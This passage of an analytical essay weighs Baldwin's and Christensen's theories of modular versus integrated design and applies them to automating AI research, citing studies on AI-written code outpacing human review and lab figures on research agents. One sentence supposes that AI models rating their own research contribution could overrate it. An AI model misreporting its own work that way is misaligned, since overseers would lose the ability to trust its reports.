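With Michael Jacobides and Reza Dizaji, Baldwin mapped the industry's stock market value by firm and layer. In 1985 IBM accounted for more than half of it, followed by four other vertically integrated firms. Vertical firms still dominated in 1990, though Microsoft ranked fifth and Intel sixth. By 1995 the horizontal layers accounted for about three-quarters of the industry's value, with Microsoft first and a smaller IBM second. By 2000 the vertical firms were no longer at the top of the list. Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, ranked first, while IBM had dropped to fifth and concentrated on systems, software and services.

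In Baldwin's explanation, the most profitable kind of technology had changed. All the parts of a vertical firm worked together smoothly, which gave it the advantages of a step process without bottlenecks. But a customer with a problem in one part had to abandon the whole system. During the 1970s, engineers across the industry learned to design modular systems, and the makers of add-on equipment for System/360 grew into a supply of specialized firms. Chips also became cheaper and faster on a regular schedule, so people could do more with a computer and gained more from being able to change its parts. The vertical firms could no longer set the pace of change. When IBM tried to delay using Intel's 80386 processor, it found that other computer makers would gladly use it without waiting for IBM.

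Yet chips remained highly integrated, with many dependencies among their parts, and chipmakers made them through long sequences of tightly connected steps. As chips shrank, more of the computer moved into a single indivisible part. Chips, one of the industry's most important layers, therefore became less modular even as the industry became modular between its layers.

The maps show that the transition happened, but they measure the value of firms, not designs, and the last one reflects share prices near the peak of the internet boom. In a review, Baldwin and Lyra Colfer found eight other cases of an industry splitting into layers after a modular architecture appeared. These cases lend some support to Baldwin's explanation by making coincidence less likely, but they don't show that option value caused each split.

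### A project and a portfolio

A single AI research project is close to a step process. A person or an AI system has to choose the question, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result, and a project that stops before the last step produces almost nothing. The laboratory's collection of projects is closer to a platform. For example, if separate caps for each layer don't improve the model, the laboratory keeps its old training method and loses only the resources it spent on the test.

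Baldwin makes a similar point about technology in general, arguing that people have to carry out a series of steps to create each option. In research, this means that a laboratory can benefit from variation in the value of its ideas but suffer from variation in how many experiments each step handles. Suppose the four-step process completes 8.25 experiments a week, and each experiment tests a change worth either 20 more or 20 less than the current method. The laboratory adopts only the improvements, so an experiment is worth 10 on average and a week's work is worth about 83. If researchers choose bolder ideas, worth 40 more or 40 less, the week is worth 165. But if the bolder ideas also make the steps more erratic, so that each handles either 5 or 15 experiments a week, the week is worth only about 113. That is still more than the original 83, but about a third less than the bolder ideas would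 produce without the added irregularity.

This suggests drawing the main boundaries around projects rather than the tasks inside them. Many agents could each take one project from question to result, and the laboratory would keep the best findings. This inference goes beyond what Baldwin tested, and it has two weak points. Projects may need the same computers and senior researchers, in which case one bottleneck slows them all. Their results also have to work together in the next model, and two changes that each help alone may not help when combined.

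### When AI speeds up one step

If a process consists of necessary steps, automating one of them should move the bottleneck to another. Software companies have recently been automating the writing of code on a large scale. Developers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

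Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The company did not assign the tools at random, and other methods give smaller effects, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

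Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, automated review spread from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Human review therefore looks very much like a step with a fixed capacity.

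However, the company's output exceeded that capacity because managers let more code bypass careful human review. If such review had been strictly necessary, output would have stopped there. Among the pull requests that did get a written human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Developers reversed merged changes at about the same rate as before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues point out that reversals can miss defects, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later, so a company can treat review as optional for some time before it learns whether that was a mistake.

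Software developers disagree about human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck holding back AI's gains, and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has even told its coding agents that humans must not review their code.

A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracks code further, up to its release, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits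 (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and releases by only 30 percent.

The first and last figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, explains that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140 percent, which is a fairer comparison with the 30 percent for releases and still leaves a large gap.

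Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as review. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and the effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by this factor:

growth factor = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Baldwin's minimum. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to that extreme but not at it. If we set θ at one half for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent.

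The gap may have causes other than human bottlenecks. Developers may put more changes into each release, or AI tools may split the same work into more commits. The researchers also had no direct measure of software quality. They found that new apps became more common in several of four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or the last bottleneck was the time it takes people to find and try them.

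Both studies concern software work, whereas in AI research the step after writing code is often an experiment that needs scarce computing power. A reviewer with too many pull requests can approve some without comment, but a laboratory with more experiments than its computers can handle has to shrink, delay or drop some of them.

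## How a performance shortfall favours integrated designs

Baldwin compares designs by how their parts combine. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, looked instead at whether a product can do as much as its users can make use of. He concluded that integrated designs have the advantage while products fall short of that level, and that modular designs have it once they reach it.

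### The cost of a fixed interface

A fixed interface rules out some designs. For instance, a laptop designer who has to use a standard battery can't shape it to fill the odd spaces in the case, so the laptop runs for less time than it could. In a March 2004 talk to open-source software developers, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), Christensen said that standards take away so much of engineers' freedom that they have to back away from the best that technology allows. While users are still dissatisfied with performance, a company that follows the standard loses sales to competitors that design the parts together and can offer a better product.

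*The Innovator's Solution* (2003), by Christensen and Michael Raynor, extends the argument to firms. In the early days of mainframe computers, the best design for a machine and the best way to manufacture it depended on each other, so no firm could have specialised in manufacturing mainframes that other firms had designed.

Eventually products exceed what most users need. In the 2004 talk, Christensen said his family's Toyota Corolla had run for about 180,000 miles without trouble. He had no use for an even more reliable car. Such customers still pay for improvements, but they want to get exactly what they need, quickly and conveniently. Modular designs make this easier because a manufacturer can combine parts to order. Standard interfaces also let more suppliers compete to make each part, which lowers prices, according to another Asymco essay.

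Christensen reported that carmakers had cut the time to design a new car from six years to two, and that Toyota could deliver a car built to a customer's specification in five days. He credited modular architecture, though better factory methods could have produced some of these gains.

He usually treated a product's design and the firm's structure together. In his view, a company with an integrated design must control every critical part, so it must also be vertically integrated. Baldwin and Colfer found that firm boundaries matched module boundaries in about two-thirds of cases, which suggests that this link is only a tendency.

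### Two trajectories

Christensen graphed the performance that customers can use against the performance that suppliers provide. Both rise over time, but what suppliers provide nearly always rises faster. Users of early word processors often had to stop typing while the Intel 286 chip caught up, but by 2004 Intel's 3-gigahertz processors were far faster than ordinary office work required.

In this invented example, a typical customer needs 100 units of performance today and 5 percent more each year. An integrated product supplies 60 units, and a modular one supplies 45 because its interfaces reduce performance by a quarter. Both improve by 20 percent a year.

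| Year | Customer's need | Integrated product | Modular product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 110 | 86 | 65 |
| 4 | 122 | 124 | 93 |
| 6 | 134 | 179 | 134 |
| 8 | 148 | 258 | 193 |

For almost four years neither product meets the customer's need, and the customer gets more from the integrated one. The modular product meets the need about two years after the integrated product does. From then on, the integrated product's extra performance is worth nothing to this customer, who can choose by price, delivery time or fit.

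A simple formula gives the delay between the two dates:

delay in years = ln[1/(1 − λ)] / ln[(1 + s)/(1 + d)]

Here λ is the share of performance lost to the interfaces, s is the yearly growth in the performance supplied, and d is the yearly growth in the customer's need. In the example, the delay is 2.2 years. It would be the same for a customer who needed twice as much, but it lengthens as d approaches s. If d equals s, a modular product that starts below the need never reaches it.

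Christensen, citing a Bell Labs researcher, reported that chip factories could fit 60 percent more transistors on a given area of silicon each year, but circuit designers could use only 20 percent more, because they lacked the time and money to design more complex circuits. At those rates, a chip design that wasted a quarter of its transistors would satisfy circuit designers only one year later than one that wasted none.

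Customers also differ in how much they need. Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002), in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*, therefore conclude that vertical integration helps most in the tiers of a market where products fall short of what customers need, and tends to be a disadvantage in the tiers where products exceed it. In the invented example, a customer who needs half as much as the typical one can use the modular product within the first year, while a customer who needs twice as much has to wait until the twelfth year. Between those two points, integrated and modular suppliers can both do well by selling to different customers.

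In the late 1990s, Cyrix and AMD sold cheaper processors than Intel, and Intel's share of entry-level computers fell from 90 to 30 percent in 18 months. Its gross profits still improved because it sold more chips to demanding customers at higher margins. This supports the idea that market tiers behave differently, but not the claim about modularity, since Intel's rivals also sold highly integrated chips.

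### The disk-drive industry

The theory grew out of a history of computer disk drives. Christensen's *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) describes how large integrated firms led the industry in its early years. IBM and Control Data, which made drives for their own computers, developed many of the key technologies.

New firms then introduced a series of smaller drives, each with a different arrangement of parts. In an 8-inch drive, a motor in the corner typically turned the disks with pulleys and a belt. To shrink the drive to 5.25 inches, engineers put a flat, low-voltage motor underneath the disks. The small drives stored too little for the leading firms' best customers, so those firms concentrated on better components for large drives and left the new markets to the new firms.

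Christensen used the capacity of the disk that came with the median-priced computer in each market each year as his measure of what customers needed. He measured supply by averaging the capacities of new drives of each size. Supply grew faster, so each new size eventually stored enough for an established market, and the new firms entered it. Competition drove out most of the integrated firms that had founded the industry, and networks of specialized, less integrated firms replaced them.

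The leading firms had sensible reasons to ignore the small drives. Christensen liked to tell a similar story, which he had heard from Intel's Andy Grove, about Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold minicomputers for about $250,000 each and needed gross margins of about 45 percent to cover its sales and support costs. Its managers could invest in machines that would sell for $500,000 with 60 percent margins, or in personal computers that would sell for $2,000 with margins falling toward 20 percent. Digital's customers also had no use for the early personal computers.

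This history is better evidence about which firms survive than about which designs are best. It does not show whether disk drives became more modular, and the smaller drives were complete redesigns. Christensen noted that capacity grew at similar rates in drives of different sizes, probably because their makers had access to the same improvements in components. Baldwin and Clark could cite this as an example of option value, because it shows how firms benefit when they can adopt better parts without inventing them.

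One episode does support the claim about tiers. Seagate, which made drives for personal computers, bought Control Data's disk-drive business in 1989 and could then make advanced components such as thin-film heads. This gave it a strong position in drives for engineering workstations. But by 1993 it had become a weak third in drives for personal computers, behind two firms that had pioneered the 3.5-inch drive. Making its own advanced components seems to have helped Seagate more in workstations, the more demanding market, than in personal computers.

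Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, acknowledge that the original theory of how new firms displace established ones described a correlation. Later research added causes, including how firms allocate money and their dependence on existing customers. In one test of the theory's predictions, Raynor and his colleagues classified 48 new ventures at Intel without knowing their outcomes, and the theory helped predict which survived. But that study tested whether established firms or newcomers succeed with each kind of innovation. There is much less direct evidence for the claim that modular designs win once products are good enough, for which Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman offered a deductive model.

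### Where integration and profit move

Christensen argued that when two parts meet, one has to adapt so that engineers can optimize whichever part is not yet good enough. He called this the law of conservation of modularity. He therefore did not expect a whole industry to become modular at once.

His example was an application that would run much better if its programmers could change 25 lines of Windows. Microsoft could not allow this because the parts of Windows depended on one another, so a small change might break something else. The application had to adapt to Windows instead. Linux is more modular, so programmers could change part of it to suit an application as long as they left the interfaces intact.

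Christensen and Raynor also claim that when one stage of an industry becomes modular and its profits disappear, an opportunity to profit from an integrated, proprietary product usually appears at an adjacent stage. In the 2004 talk, Christensen described a hypothetical designer at Compaq whose boss wants a better computer than Dell's. The designer can buy a faster processor or a larger disk, but Dell can buy the same parts. The profit therefore goes to the makers of the parts that still limit the computer's performance. IBM missed this when it entered the personal computer business. It kept design and assembly, where the profit had been, and bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft.

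Before this change, Christensen said, IBM had 70 percent of the computer market and 95 percent of its profits, while General Motors had 55 percent of the car market and 80 percent of its profits. These figures fit his claim that the designer of a not-good-enough product captures most of the profit, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the largest producer had a cost advantage. Christensen and Raynor themselves point out that integrated products often have high fixed costs, which give the largest producer such an advantage.

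Integration can also move from a product to the process that makes it. Christensen expected handheld devices such as the BlackBerry to need custom chips with only the functions each device required. Chip factories were too slow to supply them. Chipmakers had optimized each machine separately and kept large buffers of half-finished wafers between machines, so an order could take three months. Christensen predicted that factories would have to become integrated, with a continuous flow and little stock, and that machine makers would have to adapt their machines to the factory.

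The law is hard to apply in advance because it does not specify which adjacent stage will become profitable. Christensen thought Red Hat, which sold a version of Linux, made its money from software that kept the operating system running reliably. The publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that Red Hat's real skill was assembling the pieces. They disagreed about where the value lay even in an existing business, and forecasting is harder. Christensen predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed, according to Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*.

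### Options against the gap

Baldwin and Clark's formula for option value has no term for what customers need, so it can give the same value whether customers have far too little performance or far too much. Christensen tracks the gap between the performance supplied and the performance customers need, but he doesn't account for the cost of a trial or how much its results vary.

For the invented product, suppose each unit of performance the customer can use is worth $1, and the modular product's wider choice of parts is worth another $10. At the start, the integrated product is worth $60 and the modular one $55. The integrated product stays ahead through year five, at $128 to $122, but by year six the modular product leads by $144 to $134. This is the sequence Christensen describes. If the wider choice is worth $35 instead, the modular product leads by $80 to $60 at the start, even though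 it then supplies less than half of the performance the customer needs, and it never falls behind.

Options can also make a product improve faster. Suppose the maker of the modular product keeps the best version of each part, and the product therefore improves by 30 percent a year while the integrated product improves by 20 percent. The modular product then overtakes the integrated one after about 3.6 years, when both still fall slightly short of what the typical customer needs.

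Christensen's sequence therefore holds only if modular designs improve too slowly during the shortfall to make up for the performance lost to their interfaces. The Asymco essay assumes that integrated designs improve faster, because engineers who control all the parts can try changes more quickly. That is plausible when engineers can't test a part without the rest of the product. Baldwin and Clark's argument seems stronger when a part has its own cheap, reliable test.

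The two theories agree about desktop computers in the 1990s. Computers were good enough for most office work, so Christensen's theory favors a modular machine. Baldwin and Clark's theory also favors one, because chips and disk drives were improving quickly and standard interfaces made them easy to replace. Both theories also explain why the processor stayed integrated. Christensen attributes this to users who still wanted more speed, and Baldwin to the many dependencies among the processor's parts.

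They conflict over IBM's System/360. Christensen treated the first two decades of computing as an integrated era, when computers were not good enough for customers and IBM prevailed because it made everything itself. Yet System/360, which IBM designed in that era, was modular. If customers needed more performance than any computer offered, IBM should have lost sales to makers of fully integrated machines because of its fixed interfaces. Instead, IBM dominated the market.

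Part of this conflict comes from confusing design with ownership. IBM was a vertically integrated firm that sold a modular family of computers. The connection between a processor and a tape drive could also be standard while the processor's design still depended on how IBM manufactured it. Even so, customers chose a system with fixed interfaces when computing power was scarce. Option value explains this choice directly, since part of the system's appeal was that customers could keep their software when they upgraded.

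Christensen could reply that the customers' most serious problem was having to rewrite all their software, so compatibility was itself the performance they lacked. That may be true, but the theory can explain almost any outcome if we decide what was "not good enough" after we know which product won. To apply it fairly to AI research, we need to define "not good enough" in advance.

### What would be good enough for AI research

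An automated research system is good enough for a type of work if the laboratory would rather have work of the same quality sooner, more cheaply, or better adapted to its tools than higher-quality work. This follows Christensen and Raynor's test of what customers will pay extra for. If researchers regularly choose a cheaper model over the most capable one and are satisfied with the results, the shortfall has probably ended for that type of work.

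Whether a system is good enough will depend on the type of work, as it does on the tier of customer. A system might be good enough to fix an error in the software that loads training data, but not to carry out the whole project on layer caps, let alone decide whether layer caps are worth studying.

There may also be no obvious point at which research becomes good enough. In Christensen's example, drivers could not use all the power of a new engine because the police enforce speed limits. Nothing similar limits the value of a better training method, and a laboratory's needs grow whenever a competitor improves. By the formula above, a modular system might then take a very long time to catch up. However, a laboratory's computers and staff can test only so many ideas, so a system could supply more hypotheses than the laboratory can use while their quality still falls short.

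The best available figures on the shortfall come mainly from the laboratories. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. But Help Net Security's article on the announcement, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

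This figure covers only successful tasks, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all their tasks in that range without help. It is only a rough measure of quality, because interventions can range from answering one question about a file to rescuing a failing experiment. It still suggests a real shortfall, since a laboratory that must keep someone available throughout a task saves much less labor than one that can leave the agent alone.

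Anthropic's figures show faster change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimates that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate would be inflated if those models overrate their own contribution.

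In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam examines OpenAI's results on real research tasks using the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a system can complete four times out of five. He reads the trend as flat. His analysis is independent, but the measurements are OpenAI's.

These findings can all be correct, because they come from different companies and measure different things. A laboratory can give AI a larger share of its work by assigning it more tasks of the same length, without the system becoming reliable on longer ones. The share of work that AI leads is closer to a measure of adoption, while the 80 percent horizon is closer to what Christensen means by performance. The horizon is probably more relevant for a research agent that has to carry a project from question to result, and it gives little reason to think the shortfall has ended.

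The shortfall may be smaller for writing code. The managers in the study by He and colleagues let more code bypass human review, like customers who find a product good enough and care more about speed. That judgment is riskier in research, where a coding error can affect months of experiments before anyone finds it.

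## Industries that stayed integrated or became integrated again

Christensen's theory says that an industry's designs start out integrated and later become modular. IBM's System/360 was an exception because it was modular too early. In other industries, integrated designs or integrated firms survived long after modular rivals appeared, or came back after modular designs had won. Christensen and his colleagues accounted for some of these cases in 2002, when they wrote that customers' needs can jump and open a new performance gap that only integrated designs can fill. A return to integrated designs therefore contradicts the theory only if no new gap caused it.

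### Bicycle drivetrains

Most research on such cases records which firms owned which stages of production. Fixson and Park (2007), in *The Power of Integrality*, also measured the design itself. They scored bicycle drivetrains from 1980 to 1990 on how many parts each function depended on and how freely parts from different makers could be combined.

At the start of the decade, a bicycle maker could buy the shifter, derailleur, freewheel, chain, hub and brake levers from six different firms, and they would fit together. More than 50 firms supplied these parts, and over half of those firms made at most three of the six. But riders had to find each gear by feel, moving the lever until the derailleur pushed the chain onto the right sprocket.

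In 1985 the Japanese firm Shimano introduced index shifting for bicycles, in which each click of the shift lever lines up the chain with one sprocket. To get the necessary precision, Shimano redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain together, and these parts no longer worked with other firms' parts. In 1989 it added the hub to the joint design, along with a freewheel that let riders change gear while pedaling hard.

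| Share of new models | 1984 | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road bicycles with all six parts from one supplier | 5.6% | 13.4% | 38.8% | 94.2% |
| Mountain bicycles with all six parts from one supplier | no data | 7.0% | 46.8% | 94.3% |
| Road bicycles with Shimano index shifting | none | 3% | 51% | 57% |

By 1990 Shimano also supplied almost 80 percent of mountain bicycle models. Large rivals such as SunTour and Campagnolo had to develop complete index systems of their own, and took years to match Shimano's because they could not easily tell which part made the difference. Small firms had a worse problem, because a firm that made only chains now had hardly any derailleurs and freewheels that its chains would fit, however good the chains were.

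Shimano's timing helped, since riders on rough ground want to keep both hands on the handlebar. Shimano also gave dealers the special tools for free and sent technicians to train them. Neither advertising nor pricing explains the result, since Fixson and Park found no clear difference in how much the three main firms advertised in the leading bicycle magazine, and all three sold sets across the price range.

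An earlier failure strengthens the case because it shows that incompatibility alone was not enough to win the market. In the early 1980s, Shimano launched a set of incompatible parts designed for better aerodynamics and tried to make dealers buy the tools for them. Most customers saw no value in the set, and Shimano went back to interchangeable parts.

The design changes do not explain the whole shift. Brake levers had no part in index shifting, but by 1990 their supply was as concentrated as that of the other parts. Bicycle makers may have found it easier to buy a complete set. The market shares are also estimates, based on the number of models that came with each firm's parts rather than the number of bicycles sold.

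Shimano introduced index shifting on its best road bicycle parts and did not bring it to mountain bicycles until two years later. Fixson and Park therefore see a deliberate move by one firm rather than a response to a change in demand, although mountain biking did create the kind of new need that Christensen's theory requires. The gap between what riders wanted and what existing parts offered may have become visible only when Shimano showed riders that it could fill it, which makes such gaps hard to identify in advance.

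For Baldwin and Clark, the case shows how large the gain from joint design can be. A bicycle maker with three suppliers of each part could assemble 729 different drivetrains. It had only three choices once the parts came in three incompatible sets, and it accepted the loss of variety. Fixson and Park propose adding "re-integrating" to Baldwin and Clark's six basic design moves, which cover only creating and modifying modular designs.

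### Chips, radios and chemicals

Even the computer industry began to integrate component production only after the transistor arrived. *Vertical Integration and Dis-integration of Computer Firms* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) traces American computer makers from the early 1950s to the mid-1980s. At first, IBM and its rivals mainly bought their electronic tubes from other firms. The largest computer makers later began producing some or all of their own transistors, and in the 1960s IBM also made integrated circuits. It then turned to outside suppliers for microprocessors.

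IBM made its own integrated circuits partly because the chips contained elements of the larger system, so engineers had to develop the two in close coordination. IBM also feared that strategic information would leak and that key components would run short. Both fears are reasons to own a supplier even if its product has a standard interface.

Patents can also keep a modular product inside one company. In *Organizing the Electronic Century*, Langlois (2007) describes early radio as a fairly modular product that RCA controlled through its rights to more than 2,000 patents. He argues that a firm in this position can leave much of a design's option value unused until competition forces it to change.

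The chip industry later split into design houses, which have no factories, and foundries, which manufacture for them, but some integrated chipmakers survived. *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization* (2013) uses detailed data on individual firms to explain how. The firms that stayed integrated put more emphasis on systemic innovations, which require changes at several stages of production. They also traded with the specialists, so they could use the market for some stages and keep the ability to coordinate the rest.

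Ernst (2004), in *Limits to Modularity*, saw a stronger pull toward integration, based on interviews in 2002 and 2003 at 60 companies and 15 research institutions involved in chip design. As engineers shrank chip features and put whole systems on a single chip, design and manufacturing again came to depend on each other. Checking that a design would work and could be manufactured took 60 to 70 percent of hardware design time. Ernst concluded that power was shifting back to firms that understood both the system and the manufacturing process. Nvidia and other design houses have since grown very large without owning factories, so integrated firms did not drive out the specialists.

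Macher and Mowery (2004), in *Vertical Specialization and Industry Structure in High Technology Industries*, found that chemical firms had brought stages of production back together after decades of specialization, while the computer and semiconductor industries had become more specialized over the preceding ten years. Fixson and Park, summarizing the same research, add that the chemical industry had split into commodity and specialty segments and that the specialty firms were the ones re-integrating. This would fit Christensen's claim about demanding tiers if specialty customers need more than standard products offer, although the finding is about ownership rather than design.

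### The modularity trap

A firm that works within fixed interfaces for years can forget why they were designed that way. Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki called this danger the modularity trap. In Ernst's summary of their work, a technology starts out interdependent, becomes modular as engineers learn how its parts affect each other, and then reaches the limit of the modular design. The next improvement changes how the parts interact, and firms that have become good only at making or assembling separate parts cannot adopt it.

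The evidence comes from the heads that read and write data in disk drives. When thin-film heads replaced iron-oxide ones, the drive makers that also made heads adopted them years before the independent head suppliers did. The next generation, magneto-resistive heads, was more demanding still, because the design of the head and the designs of the disks, moving arm and electronics depended on each other. IBM, Hitachi and Fujitsu made their own heads and could work out these dependencies. Western Digital, Maxtor, NEC and Toshiba lacked the necessary knowledge of the whole drive.

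*Towards a dynamics of modularity* (2005), a later chapter by Chesbrough, adds that a firm's past habits can make the modularity trap harder to escape. To avoid the trap, a firm has to act before the interfaces fail. Bouamama and Shibata therefore say in *Quantifying the emergence of modularity trap Case of Hard Disc Drive industry* that choosing a modular design often requires forecasting technological shifts.

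The trap affects firms whose interfaces were once right, whereas premature modularization, which Baldwin warned against, means committing to interfaces before anyone understands the dependencies. MacDuffie describes how firms that outsource part of a product may discover unexpected dependencies while coordinating with the supplier, and then take back some of the design or production. The chain of services in the project on layer caps was also modularized too early.

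Both mistakes look like success at first, because the parts pass their own tests and the suppliers deliver what the specification requires. The firm notices the problem only when it needs something the specification left out.

### Paying to stay integrated

If rebuilding lost knowledge is slow and expensive, a firm may do better to keep that knowledge through years when it earns nothing from it. *Integrative Capabilities, Vertical Integration, and Innovation Over Successive Technology Lifecycles* (Helfat and Campo-Rembado, 2016) uses a theoretical model to show that keeping the knowledge can be rational even if the firm loses money for a time to cheaper, specialized rivals. The argument applies to industries where systemic innovations arrive repeatedly.

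A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose staying integrated costs a firm c more each year than specializing, and the next generation will arrive in T years. With probability p it will require integration, and being ready for it will then be worth V. At a yearly interest rate of r, the firm should stay integrated if:

c × [(1 + r)^T − 1] / r < p × V

The left side is the total extra cost, with interest, by the time the new generation arrives. If c is $10 million, V is $60 million, r is 10 percent and the firm is certain that the next generation will require integration, it can afford to wait a little under five years. If the chance is one in two, it can afford to wait less than three years.

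The firm therefore has to forecast both when the next generation will come and what it will require. Tuck School of Business' *What Managers Can Learn From the Microchip Industry* quotes Helfat saying that managers who expect a long period of standardized technology may be unwilling to bear the cost of staying integrated. The decision to specialize is also harder to reverse than to make. As Malerba and colleagues point out, a firm can directly compare a component it makes with a supplier's, but once it stops making the component, it can only guess how good its own would be.

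This argument explains why integrated firms can survive a modular period, but not why customers would prefer an integrated product during it. An integrated firm might sell fully modular products for ten years while it waits for that period to end.

### Smartphones and needs that keep growing

The iPhone, introduced in 2007, raises doubts about whether products ever become good enough. Apple designs the phone and its operating system together, while Android phone makers combine their own hardware with Google's software. Christensen kept expecting Android to displace the iPhone, but the iPhone kept growing.

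Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and strategy newsletter Stratechery, thinks Christensen misjudged people who buy products for their own use. He argues that these buyers care most about ease of use, which is "impossible to overshoot". They soon take each improvement for granted and want the next one, so a modular phone never catches up with their expectations. In the earlier formula for the delay between integrated and modular products, this amounts to setting d, the growth of need, equal to s, the growth of performance.

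Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* answers that nobody values anything infinitely. Hardly anyone would pay $10,000 for an iPhone with ten times the speed, storage and screen resolution. But even the best phones run out of battery and storage, so customers still have unmet needs. Christensen's theory predicts that an integrated product will win when that is true. The article also notes that the iPhone is already partly modular, since Apple buys important components and relies on other developers for apps.

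The two explanations have the same implications for today's market but different ones for the future, and that difference may be impossible to observe. In the earlier invented example, need grew by 5 percent a year and the delay was 2.2 years. If need grows by 15 percent a year instead, the delay is 6.8 years. At 19 percent it is 34 years, which is effectively permanent for a phone maker.

As with System/360, the reply makes the theory unfalsifiable if we judge what was not good enough only by which product won. A fair test would track how much extra buyers will pay for improvements such as a longer-lasting battery or a faster processor. It would count against the theory if buyers stopped paying extra for such improvements but still chose integrated phones because they worked better as a whole. It would also count against the theory if modular phones won while buyers were still paying a lot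 for performance that only integrated phones offered.

Christensen made a forecast, and it failed. Either his theory was wrong about phones, or it was too little help in judging what buyers still lacked. Defenders of the theory can choose the second explanation, but that would make the theory less useful for forecasting than it seemed.

### Checking Christensen's own examples

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had used as examples of disruption, in which newcomers with simpler or cheaper products overtake established firms. They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each case and did not mention the theory until the end of the conversation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* sets out how the experts' judgments compared with four elements of the theory:

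| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | Cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) | 24 (31%) |
| Their products came to exceed customers' needs | 17 (22%) | 60 (78%) |
| They were capable of responding to the newcomer | 47 (61%) | 30 (39%) |
| They floundered as a result | 48 (62%) | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9 percent, fit all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, we would expect four or five cases to fit all four by chance. Seven is not much more, though there are too few cases to show that the elements are unrelated.

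This tests the theory of disruption, and the claim about modular and integrated designs is only one part of that theory. Many of the cases, such as community colleges and department stores, have no obvious product architecture. But the claim about designs also relies on the idea that products catch up with what people need, and the experts rejected that idea for most cases. When local networks became faster, for instance, customers found uses for the extra capacity. An expert on the business of health care asked whether the risk of death in surgery could be lower than patients need.

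The result isn't conclusive, because the experts may have set a higher standard than the theory requires. A product can be good enough for customers to care more about price or convenience without exceeding all their needs. Other experts might also have judged some cases differently. But if overshoot is this uncommon in examples that Christensen and Raynor chose themselves, we should not assume that it will happen on schedule in a new industry.

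### When the sequence holds and when it reverses

The cases suggest that a technology will move from integrated to modular designs, and stay modular, under these conditions:

- People can specify what each part has to do, verify that it does it, and predict how the parts will behave together. The Christensen Institute defines a modular interface by these three properties.
- New versions of a part fit the existing interfaces without forcing changes in the parts around them.
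- Several capable suppliers, whether separate firms or teams within one firm, compete to improve each part.
- Users gain more from being able to choose and replace parts than they would from the extra performance of a joint design.

The sequence reverses when joint design improves the product enough that users will give up that choice, and someone understands the parts well enough to achieve the improvement. The improvement may come from a new component that changes what the parts around it have to do, like the magneto-resistive head, or from redesigning familiar parts together, as with index shifting. Both conditions are necessary. Customers did not want Shimano's aerodynamic parts, although the company knew how to make them. NEC and Toshiba needed magneto-resistive heads but did not know how to use them well.

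A firm may own several stages of production because it holds the patents, fears a shortage or expects the next generation of its product to need joint design. None of these reasons shows that an integrated design is better now, so ownership has to be considered separately from design.

A return to integration can also be brief. According to research that Fixson and Park cite, the arrival of the microprocessor in 1969 made numerical controllers, the devices that direct machine tools, more integrated for only a few years. Once their makers had absorbed the new technology, they returned to modular designs.

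## Which stages of AI research can be specified and checked

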